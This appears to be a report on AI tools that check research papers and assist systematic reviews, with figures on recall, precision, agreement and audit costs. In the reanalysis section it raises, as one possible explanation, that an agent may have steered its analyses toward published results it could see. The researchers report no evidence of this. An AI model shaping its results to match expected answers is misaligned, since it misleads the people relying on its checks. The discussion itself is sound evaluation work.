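Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the tool uses, found 16 (55.2%). With so few errors, the tool's true recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The corrections and retractions were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. This could have raised both figures, but is less likely to explain the gap between them.

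The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but comparing it with Google's result exaggerates the progress since then. The 21.1% covers all the subjects in SPOT and includes many errors in figures. The original grading also required an exact match with the recorded error, while Google's accepted any description that meant the same thing.

Google reported no precision figure for its test, and the closest substitute is a survey of authors. The company offered the tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), and reviewed more than 4,700 papers. These pilots used an older model than the SPOT test did.

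| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback was mostly or all factually grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Over 90% of the authors who replied found the feedback helpful, yet more than a third would not say that it was mostly grounded in fact. Feedback with several false alarms can still help an author if it finds one real error in a proof a week before the deadline. The replies cover fewer than one in five of the papers, and authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to reply.

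Authors also reported that the tool had marked correct proofs as wrong. It had trouble reading some PDFs and made mistakes about dates. Google says it has dealt with the PDF and date problems but is still working on the errors about proofs. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, note that authors could easily tell useful comments from invented ones because they were experts in their fields. An official reading such comments on somebody else's paper would find this much harder.

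Jayaram and colleagues describe four levels of collaboration between people and AI in reviewing papers.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | A risk they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | Checks a draft before submission | The author | Weak papers lose their obvious faults and look stronger than they are |
| 2. Tool for reviewers | Points out possible flaws and drafts reviews | The reviewer | Reviewers spend their time checking the AI, or defend its mistakes |
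| 3. Supporting reviewer | Writes its own technical review | The editor | False criticisms influence the decision |
| 4. Full automation | Reviews and decides | The AI | Reviews reflect a narrower range of opinion |

They add a level 3.5, at which the AI also rates the paper or recommends whether to accept it. Both pilots were at level 1. A ministry that screens published papers would be closer to level 3, and the authors usually wouldn't be there to answer a false criticism. The pilots therefore don't show that the tool is ready for that use.

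Google released a successor, Deep Review, to the public on October 14, 2026. *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the pilots had by then covered more than 15,000 manuscripts at four conferences. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes and attaches each comment to the passage it concerns. *No. 030* (Torres, 2026) reports that users get two free reviews a week. That is enough for an official with one important paper, but not for screening a whole field.

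### Error checks in mathematics and medicine

In mathematics, a model can prove that a paper contains an error by giving a counterexample. If the paper says that something holds for every number and the model names a number for which it fails, anyone who can follow the calculation can confirm the error. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) describes a study that used this approach on papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol picked out each paper's main theorems and searched for counterexamples, which were then checked and graded by severity.

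| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording leaves a gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with a major error fell from 6.0% to 1.5%. The second figure represents only two papers, but if the true rate had stayed at 6%, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing so few. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If that is part of the reason, some of the improvement isn't real. Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem, since software verifies every step.

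In a smaller trial, described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one he had co-written, and all five were real. This is encouraging, but with so few cases, long-run precision could be as low as about 50%. The trial also can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the other papers contain.

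In November 2026, news outlets reported that AI beats human reviewers at finding errors in medical papers. The reports were based on a medRxiv preprint led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* explains that the preprint extends a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers each assessed reports of clinical trials without knowing that they contained planted methodological errors. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. The 15 language models in the new study found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best.

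The models could have learned about the 2008 experiment in training. To reduce that risk, Rust's team added randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error (Gomenyuk, 2026, in the Russian magazine *N + 1*). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in this set. Average review time ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across models.

These percentages all measure recall, so a model that criticised every sentence could score well. The human reviewers also had a different task, since they were assessing whole manuscripts and had no reason to suspect planted errors. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed list of answers without knowing which model had written each review. However, the best-scoring model comes from the same company as the graders, so it would be worth having people regrade a sample.

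The results are still strong evidence that current models notice common methodological faults that human reviewers overlook, but they don't show how many flags an auditor would have to reject to find those faults.

### Rerunning the analysis

A paper can be internally consistent and still report numbers that its data don't support. Finding such errors requires reanalysing the data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had AI agents do this for 180 studies from the SCORE programme. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a short statement of the claim, the paper and the dataset, but not the authors' code. The agent had to choose an analysis, write and run the code, and report the result, without copying any statistic from the paper. It did this five times for each study, starting afresh each time. The researchers averaged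 the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.

The agent failed to produce a usable effect size for 11 studies. Among the other 169, it reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of cases. Its effect size was within 0.05 Cohen's d of the published one in 24% and within 0.20 in 50%. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, did slightly better on effect sizes (34% and 31% within 0.05) and about the same on conclusions.

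The match rate for effect sizes was low partly because the original data were unavailable for some studies. For those, the agent analysed data from a later replication, where the effect may really have been different. Matches were more common when the agent had the original data.

For 82 studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with the people who had reanalysed the same data for Aczel and colleagues' robustness project. The comparison uses average effect sizes per study for both the agent and the people, so the human figures differ from those Aczel and colleagues reported for individual reanalyses.

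| Agreement with the published result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

This table doesn't show that the agent is the better analyst, because the human analysts could use any method they could defend, while the agent's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper. Every original study also supported its claim, so a program that always answered "supported" would have matched 100% of the conclusions without opening the data. Because the study included no papers with errors planted in their analyses, it can't show how often the agent would catch such an error.

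Another result makes agreement harder to interpret. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test after removing the methods section from each paper, and again with only the abstract. The share of effect sizes within 0.05 was 24% with the full paper, 24% without the methods and 22% with the abstract alone. The agent seems to pick a plausible analysis from the claim and the dataset's columns, since removing the methods should have made its results worse if it had been following the paper's procedure step by step.

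A match therefore shows that one reasonable analysis gives an answer similar to the published number, but doesn't confirm that the method described in the paper produces that number. It is evidence of robustness more than of reproducibility. A mismatch is just as ambiguous, because the agent and the authors may have chosen different but equally reasonable analyses.

The agent's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' averages. If the agent and the reanalysts had recovered the same effects from the same data, their results should have been more closely related. One possible reason is that the agent could see the published results and chose analyses that came close to them. Some of the papers may also have been in its training data. The researchers asked the model to recall effect sizes without the data and checked its reasoning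 for signs of copying. They found no evidence of either problem but acknowledge that subtler influences could remain. A few studies with extreme effect sizes could also have weakened the correlation.

Agents also make mistakes. In 20 of the 6,300 runs across all models and conditions, the effect size was above 10, which is rarely plausible in social science. In nine of these, the agent had entered the result of one statistical test as if it came from another, which produced a Cohen's d of about 40,000. The researchers caught these because they had planned to inspect any effect that large by hand, but this check would have missed a similar error that turned 0.20 into 0.35.

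The cost is modest, since each run stopped at $5 or 100 messages. Missing data is a bigger obstacle, as it was for Miske and colleagues. Where the authors have shared both data and code, a checker should run their code first, because that tests reproducibility directly. It can then have several agents analyse the data without seeing the paper's results. The claim record should list the outcome of rerunning the code separately from the outcome of the agents' analyses.

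### How many flags are right when most papers are sound

A checker that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Suppose a funding agency screens 10,000 papers, of which 5% are seriously wrong. Its software has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90%, so it flags 90% of the seriously wrong papers. Its specificity is also 90%, so it leaves 90% of the sound papers unflagged.

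| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The software flags 1,400 papers, but only 450 of them are actually wrong, a precision of 32%. Sound papers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are wrong papers. If the agency published the list unchecked, it would cast doubt on 950 sound papers.

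In a test set where half the papers are seriously wrong, the same software would flag 90 wrong papers for every 10 sound ones, so the vendor could truthfully have advertised 90% precision. Test sets tend to contain many errors because researchers build them to measure recall. A buyer needs to know how the software performs on a collection like their own.

| Share of papers seriously wrong | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are right |
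|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 99% | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

Finding every error would barely improve the precision, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of sound papers would raise it to 83%. Published tests mostly report recall, though. Bianchi and colleagues measured a precision of 83.2%, but that figure can't be used here because it counts individual mistakes, most of them minor. Their checker found at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so flagging papers for any mistake would not help the agency choose between them. Counting only potentially serious mistakes would still flag about 27% of the papers.

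A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another system with the same accuracy examined the 1,400 flagged papers, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, it would keep 405 of the 450 correct flags and only 95 of the 950 false ones. Precision would rise to 81%, though the combined checks would miss 45 more wrong papers. But two models that read the same badly converted PDF will tend to make the same mistake, so the second check should start from the original pages or use a different method, such as rerunning the analysis.

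Only 50 of the 8,600 unflagged papers (0.6%) are seriously wrong, compared with 5% of all the papers checked. This helps a ministry that checks only the papers it is about to rely on. If it screened the 40 papers behind this year's decisions, it could expect about six flags, two of them correct, and one person could look into all six before the ministry spent the money.

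## Assessing medical studies for evidence reviews

In a systematic review, researchers gather every study that bears on a question, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the results. Medical guideline panels use these reviews to decide which treatments to recommend. Language models now do some of the work of a review. The best-documented system was better at finding relevant studies and copying out their numbers than the people its developers compared it with. Models from 2025 agreed poorly with human reviewers when judging bias, but human reviewers also agree poorly with one another.

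### From studies to a recommendation

Suppose a panel has to decide whether doctors should offer a new pill meant to prevent heart attacks. Its reviewers search medical databases and get thousands of records, then work through the steps in the table. At most steps, two people work separately and then resolve any disagreements.

| Step | What the reviewers do | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Discard records that do not address the question | Mostly reading |
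| Data extraction | Copy out each trial's numbers, such as heart attacks in each group | Mostly reading |
| Risk of bias | Decide whether a trial's methods could have distorted its result | Judgement |
| Pooling | Combine the trials into one estimate | Calculation |
| Certainty (GRADE) | Decide how far to trust the pooled estimate | Judgement |
| Recommendation | Weigh benefits against harms and costs | Judgement |

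A traditional review takes about 1,100 hours of work and 67 weeks, according to *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an AI system for doing reviews. The paper also cites a survey of 37 studies in which language models had covered 10 of a review's 13 steps, all except planning the review, rating the certainty of the evidence and interpreting the results.

### Screening

The system with the most published evidence is otto-SR, which a team led from the University of Toronto built on OpenAI models. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025), the team tested its screening on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original reviewers' final decisions as the answer key. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, while graduate-level human researchers had 81.7% and 98.1%.

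If a search returned 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant, then at those rates otto-SR would keep 97 of the relevant studies and the human reviewers would keep 82. Both would also keep about 200 irrelevant records. Checking each of those takes someone a few minutes, but nobody will look again at a relevant study that has been thrown out.

How accurate screening software looks depends on which human reviewers it is compared with. Elicit, a company that sells review software, says that pairs of human reviewers reach 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity on abstracts, while its own product reaches 97% and 93%. By these figures, the software saves a lot of reading but finds no more relevant studies than people do. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison tested GPT-5 and a specialised program, ASReviewLab. They found that both could rank abstracts by how likely they were to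 belong in the review, but concluded that people still need to check every abstract.

Screening also can't recover a study the search missed. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests the whole process on 86 published meta-analyses (reviews that pool their studies' numbers). One system that used a keyword search got 96.2% of its screening decisions right, but its final list contained only 45.4% of the studies in the original meta-analyses. Because nearly all records are irrelevant, a system can classify almost all of them correctly and still miss half the relevant studies.

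### Data extraction

Cao and colleagues tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Blinded adjudicators had first corrected the original reviews' data to make the answer key. The software, otto-SR, was 93.1% accurate, and the human researchers were 79.7% accurate. At those rates, if a review needs 40 numbers from its trials, the software would get about three wrong and the researchers about eight.

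*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested comparing two models' extractions as a safeguard, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee surgery. Each model filled in 384 fields, at a combined cost of $3.22. Both were fully correct in 82% of the fields. According to the abstract, at least one was fully correct in 95.1%, but the corresponding categories in the results table add up to 339 fields, or 88%.

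In the same table, GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 fields and Gemini on 58. They both fell short on 45 fields, when about 8 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In 28 of those 45, both answers were partly right, and the two models nearly always gave the same incomplete answer, so comparing them would rarely have revealed the problem. Most errors were omissions of minor details, especially about the surgery. The test was small, and the doctor who graded the answers knew they came from the models.

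The numbers that a review's conclusion depends on seem to be the hardest to extract. Vivekanantha and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4o's F1 scores often exceeded 0.85 but fell to between 0.22 and 0.50 for complex data on benefits and side effects. People find these data harder too. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two reviewers judged whether each item in the output of three older models was an error. They agreed on 90% to 96% of the background items but only 76% to 87% of the outcome data.

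### How one swapped column changes a recommendation

Suppose the review of the heart pill includes three trials, each with 500 patients on the pill and 500 on a placebo. In the third trial's table the placebo column comes first, and the software copies the two columns the wrong way round.

| | Heart attacks, pill | Heart attacks, placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
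| Trial 2 | 45 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Trial 3, correct | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Trial 3, swapped | 60 | 30 | 2.00 |
| **Pooled, correct** | 115 | 180 | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| **Pooled, with the swap** | 145 | 150 | 0.97 (0.78 to 1.20) |

The risk ratio is the risk on the pill divided by the risk on the placebo, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval. The groups are all the same size, so a standard pooling method, Mantel–Haenszel, divides one total by the other. With the correct data, the pill prevents about 43 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, and the panel would probably recommend it. With the swap, the estimate falls to about 3, the interval includes both a useful benefit and a real harm, and the panel would have no good reason to pay for the pill.

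The swap also lowers the certainty rating, because the three trials now seem to contradict one another. That contradiction might prompt somebody to recheck the third paper. The swap would be more dangerous if the third trial had really found harm, because it would then make that trial agree with the other two, and nobody would have a reason to check.

### Risk of bias and Cohen's kappa

The standard tool for judging bias in randomised trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, which publishes many of medicine's most trusted reviews. It covers five possible sources of bias: how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients got the treatment as planned, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Reviewers rate each one, and then the whole trial, as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

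Simple agreement is a misleading measure of how well two raters match. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 studies and each calls 80 of them low risk.

| | B: low risk | B: not low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low risk | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: not low risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 studies. But two people who handed out the same ratings at random would both say "low risk" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not low risk" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for 68% agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

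kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are usually called "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". If two reviewers each rated 80% of studies low risk, a program that rated every study low risk would agree with either reviewer 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

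Kappa can also understate agreement when most studies fall into one category. If each reviewer had called only half the studies low risk, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.71 for the table above. One study's kappa is not comparable with another's AC2.

### What "accuracy" means when reviewers disagree

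Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses. OpenAI's o3 and a new panel of three people each rated the trials' risk of bias without seeing the original reviewers' ratings. The table shows weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement.

| Overall ratings compared | Same rating | Kappa |
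|---|---|---|
| Panel members with one another | 70% | 0.56 |
| Original reviewers and the new panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| o3 and the new panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| o3 and the original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 |

The panel and the original reviewers gave the same rating to only 54% of the trials, so software that reproduced the panel's ratings perfectly would have scored 54% against the original reviewers. Accuracy on this task measures how closely a system matches one particular group of people, and a low score could result from errors by the system or by that group.

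Even so, o3 agreed with each group less than the two groups agreed with each other. Its most common error was rating risk too high. It rated 17 trials as high risk, while the panel rated 11 that way and the original reviewers rated 6. Only 5 of o3's 17 were among the panel's 11.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026), a larger preregistered test, compared four models' ratings with published human ratings. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials rated with Cochrane's older tool, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on 100 rated with RoB 2, where trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. The models again found too many problems. They also failed to retrieve public trial protocols, even after identifying the registration numbers, and without a protocol it is hard to tell whether researchers changed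 which results they reported. But when Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human answers on that question for trials without a protocol, overall agreement hardly improved, so the models' overly harsh ratings were the larger problem.

The models' ratings also did not agree well between sessions. When the models rated the same RoB 2 trials again in a new session, the kappas between their first and second ratings were 0.34 to 0.52.

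Cao and colleagues report a far better result for otto-SR, an AC2 of 0.98 on RoB 2, compared with 0.17 to 0.45 in Nyrhi and colleagues' test. Both figures are AC2s, so the choice of statistic can't explain the gap. The answer keys may explain it, since Nyrhi and colleagues used the ratings as published, while Cao and colleagues had adjudicators review the original ratings first. Adjudication would remove careless human ratings, but where two ratings are both defensible, the software's measured accuracy also depends on which one the adjudicators chose. Nyrhi and colleagues' models and o3 date from early 2025, so current models may do better on the same trials.

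### INSPECT-SR and trials that may not be genuine

Risk-of-bias tools assess a trial's methods on the assumption that its report is truthful, so a fabricated trial can score well if its report describes excellent methods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, reviews found that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths, partly because they included trials that may not have been genuine. Later high-quality trials found modest benefit or none.

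INSPECT-SR helps reviewers decide whether to trust a trial at all. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint, *INSPECT-SR*, which *The BMJ* published in 2026. They cite a study of 847 reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed its direction in just over 8%.

The tool has 21 checks in four groups: notices published after the trial, its conduct and governance, its text and figures, and its results. Two people should do the checks separately, before anyone assesses bias or extracts data. They then rate the trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Reviewers leave out trials with serious concerns, and run the analysis with and without those with some concerns. In user testing the median time was 45 minutes per trial, so two people checking 20 trials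 would need about 30 hours between them.

Software could save much of that time, but it suits some of the checks better than others.

| Kind of check | Examples from INSPECT-SR | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Look something up | Has the journal retracted the trial? Did the team register it late? | Nearly all of it |
| Recalculate | Do patient numbers add up? Are the averages possible (the GRIM test)? | The sums, if it reads the inputs correctly |
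| Compare documents | Does the paper match its registration? Does text or a figure appear elsewhere? | Find the differences, but not decide which ones matter |
| Judge plausibility | Could the team have recruited so fast, or done this with its reported resources? | Collect comparable trials for a person to consider |

The final rating is harder to automate than any single check because Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately set no rule for turning answers into a verdict. A retraction is usually enough to decide the rating, but a late registration may matter little. They think AI could help check results once tools meet acceptable standards, and cite RAISE, draft guidance on AI in evidence reviews. Researchers are already studying the use of AI with INSPECT-SR.

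An automated version will be difficult to test. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using the obvious answer key, which is whether a journal later retracted the trial. Retraction is slow and partly arbitrary, so when the tool flags a trial that has not been retracted, the mistake may be the journal's. Raising concerns about a trial is also not an accusation of fraud, since an honest mistake can invalidate its findings just as thoroughly.

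### Rating certainty with GRADE

GRADE is the usual method for rating a whole body of evidence. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty, and reviewers lower it for any of five reasons: risk of bias, imprecision (a wide confidence interval), inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies tested different patients or treatments from those in question) and publication bias (studies with disappointing results may be missing). The rating then determines how reviewers word their findings, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews that uses GRADE, gives the standard phrases.

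| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | It probably reduces the risk |
| Low | It may reduce the risk |
| Very low | Its effects are very uncertain |

In the heart pill example, the swapped column would lower the rating twice, for inconsistency and for imprecision, and change the conclusion from "reduces" to "may make little or no difference". Even if the GRADE assessment were done competently, the panel would have received the copying error as a finding about the evidence.

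*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested how well AI agents state this certainty. Four open models searched the literature to answer 65 questions drawn from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When allowed to find the Cochrane review itself, they scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. They most often lost points for wording that did not match the certainty. This happened in 19% to 33% of answers, and in 78% of those answers the wording was too strong.

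On 40 of the questions, Gumus also hid the review and limited the search to what was available when the review's own search was done. Scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. The agents were much better at repeating a careful synthesis than at producing one, so a high score on questions with a published answer does little to show that a system can rate new evidence. The models all ran on a laptop under a limit of 40 messages, and none were commercial. Gumus wrote the marking scheme alone, and physicians are still reviewing it.

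Fixed rules could handle part of GRADE, and the group that maintains the method is building a module called GRADErater to do this. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes one rule that could go into it, which counts how many decision thresholds the confidence interval crosses. A person still has to choose the thresholds. For example, if a panel decides that a pill must prevent at least 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients to be worth taking, software can then check whether the interval crosses that threshold.

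### Systems that repeat whole reviews

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have been published after the original searches. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao called the performance "superhuman" and said the work took two days, compared with about 12 years of human work.

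Two people had verified the extracted data behind the changed results, so those results are evidence of how software and people perform together. otto-SR does not rate the certainty of evidence. Outsiders have had no chance to repeat the test. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page for health librarians, the developers had not released the tool as of 2026, and the page's compiler could not assess it without access.

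Newer systems automate more of the review, but there is less evidence that they work. *meta-pipe* covers every step from the search to a finished manuscript, including GRADE, and requires a person's decision at five points. Its developers are still validating it. *PARIS* (2026) describes a similar system and summarises results from another, LUMEN, which uses 11 AI agents to do a review for a median of $22.65. LUMEN's results agreed in direction with published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes. This is a weak test, because a serious error can leave the direction unchanged. The heart pill's pooled risk ratio was below 1 with both the correct data (0.64) and the swapped column (0.97), so comparing directions would not have revealed the mistake.

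### Should software replace one of the two reviewers?

Reviews use two people because each catches some of the other's mistakes. The case for replacing one of them with software is strongest in screening, where a record stays in if either reviewer keeps it. Suppose each person misses 10 of every 100 relevant studies, the software misses 3, and all their mistakes are unrelated. Two people would then both miss 1 study on average, while a person and the software would both miss 0.3. Using software would also save a lot of labour, which a team could use for work that reviews often skip, such as INSPECT-SR. Nyrhi and colleagues got poor results, but even they suggest that models might serve as a second assessor of bias under supervision.

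Published accuracy figures for language models on review tasks may be too high. In *Large language models for systematic reviews*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of language models on these tasks. For 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report setting aside the test data before adjusting their instructions to the model, so they may have tuned the instructions to the same data they used to measure accuracy.

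Pairing a human reviewer with a model also has drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. When two people disagree about bias, they have to explain their ratings, and they often discover that the paper is unclear. A model that rates the same trial differently between sessions gives the human reviewer much less to argue with, and a busy reviewer may simply accept its rating. Human errors also vary between review teams. If every team used the same model, they could all make the same mistake, and a second review would no longer be an independent check on the first.

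On current evidence, a team could reasonably use software as the second reviewer in screening if it first tests the software on a few hundred of its own records. Software can also replace one of the two people extracting data, but the remaining person should copy the outcome numbers from the paper before seeing the software's version. For the heart pill, that person would copy two event counts and two group sizes per trial, which takes minutes and would have caught the swapped column. Two people should continue to assess risk of bias and apply GRADE until a current model agrees with independent reviewers at least as well as they agree with one another.

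## Deciding which judgements go to a human auditor

A human audit of a machine judgement is worth paying for when the harm it would probably prevent exceeds its cost. That depends on how likely the judgement is to be wrong, how much damage a mistake would do, and how likely the auditor is to notice it. Warning signs such as disagreement between AI models can help identify more judgements to audit. But models share many of their mistakes, so some errors set off no warning and only random checks will find them.

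### What makes a judgement high-stakes

A judgement is high-stakes if a mistake in it would do serious harm. The stakes depend on who would suffer, how badly, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how many later conclusions rest on the judgement.

| Judgement | Who suffers if it is wrong | How badly | Can anyone undo it? | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of papers on a reading list | One researcher | A wasted afternoon | Yes | Nothing |
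| Score for the text-message trial | Schools and taxpayers | Money that another scheme could have used | Partly, by stopping the scheme | One budget decision |
| Heart attack counts from a trial of the heart pill | Patients | Heart attacks or needless side effects | No | The pooled estimate, the certainty rating and the recommendation |

The stakes of a claim depend on how people use it, so software can't determine them from the paper alone. The text-message claim matters little on a reading list but a great deal in a national budget. Whoever relies on a judgement should record its stakes, and update the record when someone uses the judgement for a new purpose. A number in a shared database deserves more care if ten reviews copy it than if only one does.

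Low confidence is a separate reason for review, but a system that sends auditors only its low-confidence judgements will let through important high-confidence mistakes. Even if software is 97% sure that it copied the heart attack counts correctly, a 3% chance of swapped columns is too high when the mistake could change what doctors prescribe. A score of 0.50 for a paper on the reading list, however, needs no audit.

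### When an audit is worth its cost

Let p be a calibrated score, L the loss from relying on a false claim, c the cost of an audit, and h the chance that the auditor catches the error. "False" here means that the claim would fail the test the score predicts. Relying on the claim without an audit loses (1 − p) × L on average. With an audit, the official pays c and still loses L whenever the claim is false and the auditor misses it, for an average total of c + (1 − p) × (1 − h) × L. The audit is the cheaper option when

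(1 − p) × h × L > c

Suppose an audit costs $300 and catches 80% of errors, and the official would waste $10,000 on a pilot if the text-message claim were false. At a score of 0.60, the audit prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $3,200. The average loss prevented equals the cost of the audit at a score of 0.9625, so the official should audit every claim that scores lower. If only $1,000 were at risk, the threshold would be 0.625, and auditing the text-message claim would prevent an average loss of $320, just $20 more than the audit costs.

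| Loss from relying on a false claim | Audit below this score if auditors catch 80% of errors | Audit below this score if they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.625 | Never |
| $10,000 | 0.9625 | 0.85 |
| $100,000 | 0.996 | 0.985 |

Most replicability scores are well below 0.96, so once the possible loss reaches $10,000 the score hardly affects the decision and the official should audit nearly everything. The score is most useful for smaller losses.

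The right-hand column matters because h varies with the kind of mistake. An auditor who opens the paper will almost certainly notice swapped columns. But nobody can reliably tell from reading a paper whether a finding will replicate, and even SCORE's organised groups of forecasters were wrong about roughly three claims in ten. When h is low, the official may do better to spend the money on a small pilot.

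### Overconfident scores and wrongly rejected claims

The rule fails if the scores are too high. Suppose a system gives 100 claims a score of 0.97, and relying on a false one costs $10,000. If the scores are calibrated, three of the claims are false. Auditing all 100 would cost $30,000 and prevent about $24,000 of losses, so the official is right to skip them. If 20 are false instead, the audits would prevent $160,000 of losses, so skipping them leaves the official $130,000 worse off.

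High stakes make this more likely, because they push the threshold close to 1. In the last round of the Center for Open Science's competition, the claims with scores closest to 1 replicated far less often than expected. A safer value for p is the share of earlier claims with similar scores that passed, or the lower end of the range around that share. If a developer has no outcomes for scores above 0.9, the official should treat every higher score as 0.9.

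The opposite mistake is to reject a true claim. If M is the loss from this mistake, auditing a claim the system is about to reject is worthwhile when p × h × M exceeds c. Suppose the text-message claim had scored 0.30 and rejecting a scheme that works would cost pupils the equivalent of $5,000. An audit would then save 0.3 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $1,200 on average. This error is easy to overlook in an automated pipeline. The one in *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) extracts each value several times and automatically discards any that appears only once or twice, so nobody will find out if a discarded value was correct.

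Auditors can also wrongly reject true claims. At a score of 0.95 and a possible loss of $10,000, an audit prevents an average loss of $400. But if the auditor wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and each wrong rejection loses $5,000, the audit also causes an average loss of about $238. The net benefit of about $162 no longer covers the $300 fee.

### Disagreement between models

A common trigger for an audit is that two models give different answers. It works only if the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much depends on this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates a and b, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

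a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The table uses error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that both accept a false claim | Share of the better model's mistakes that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| The highest possible | 5% | None |

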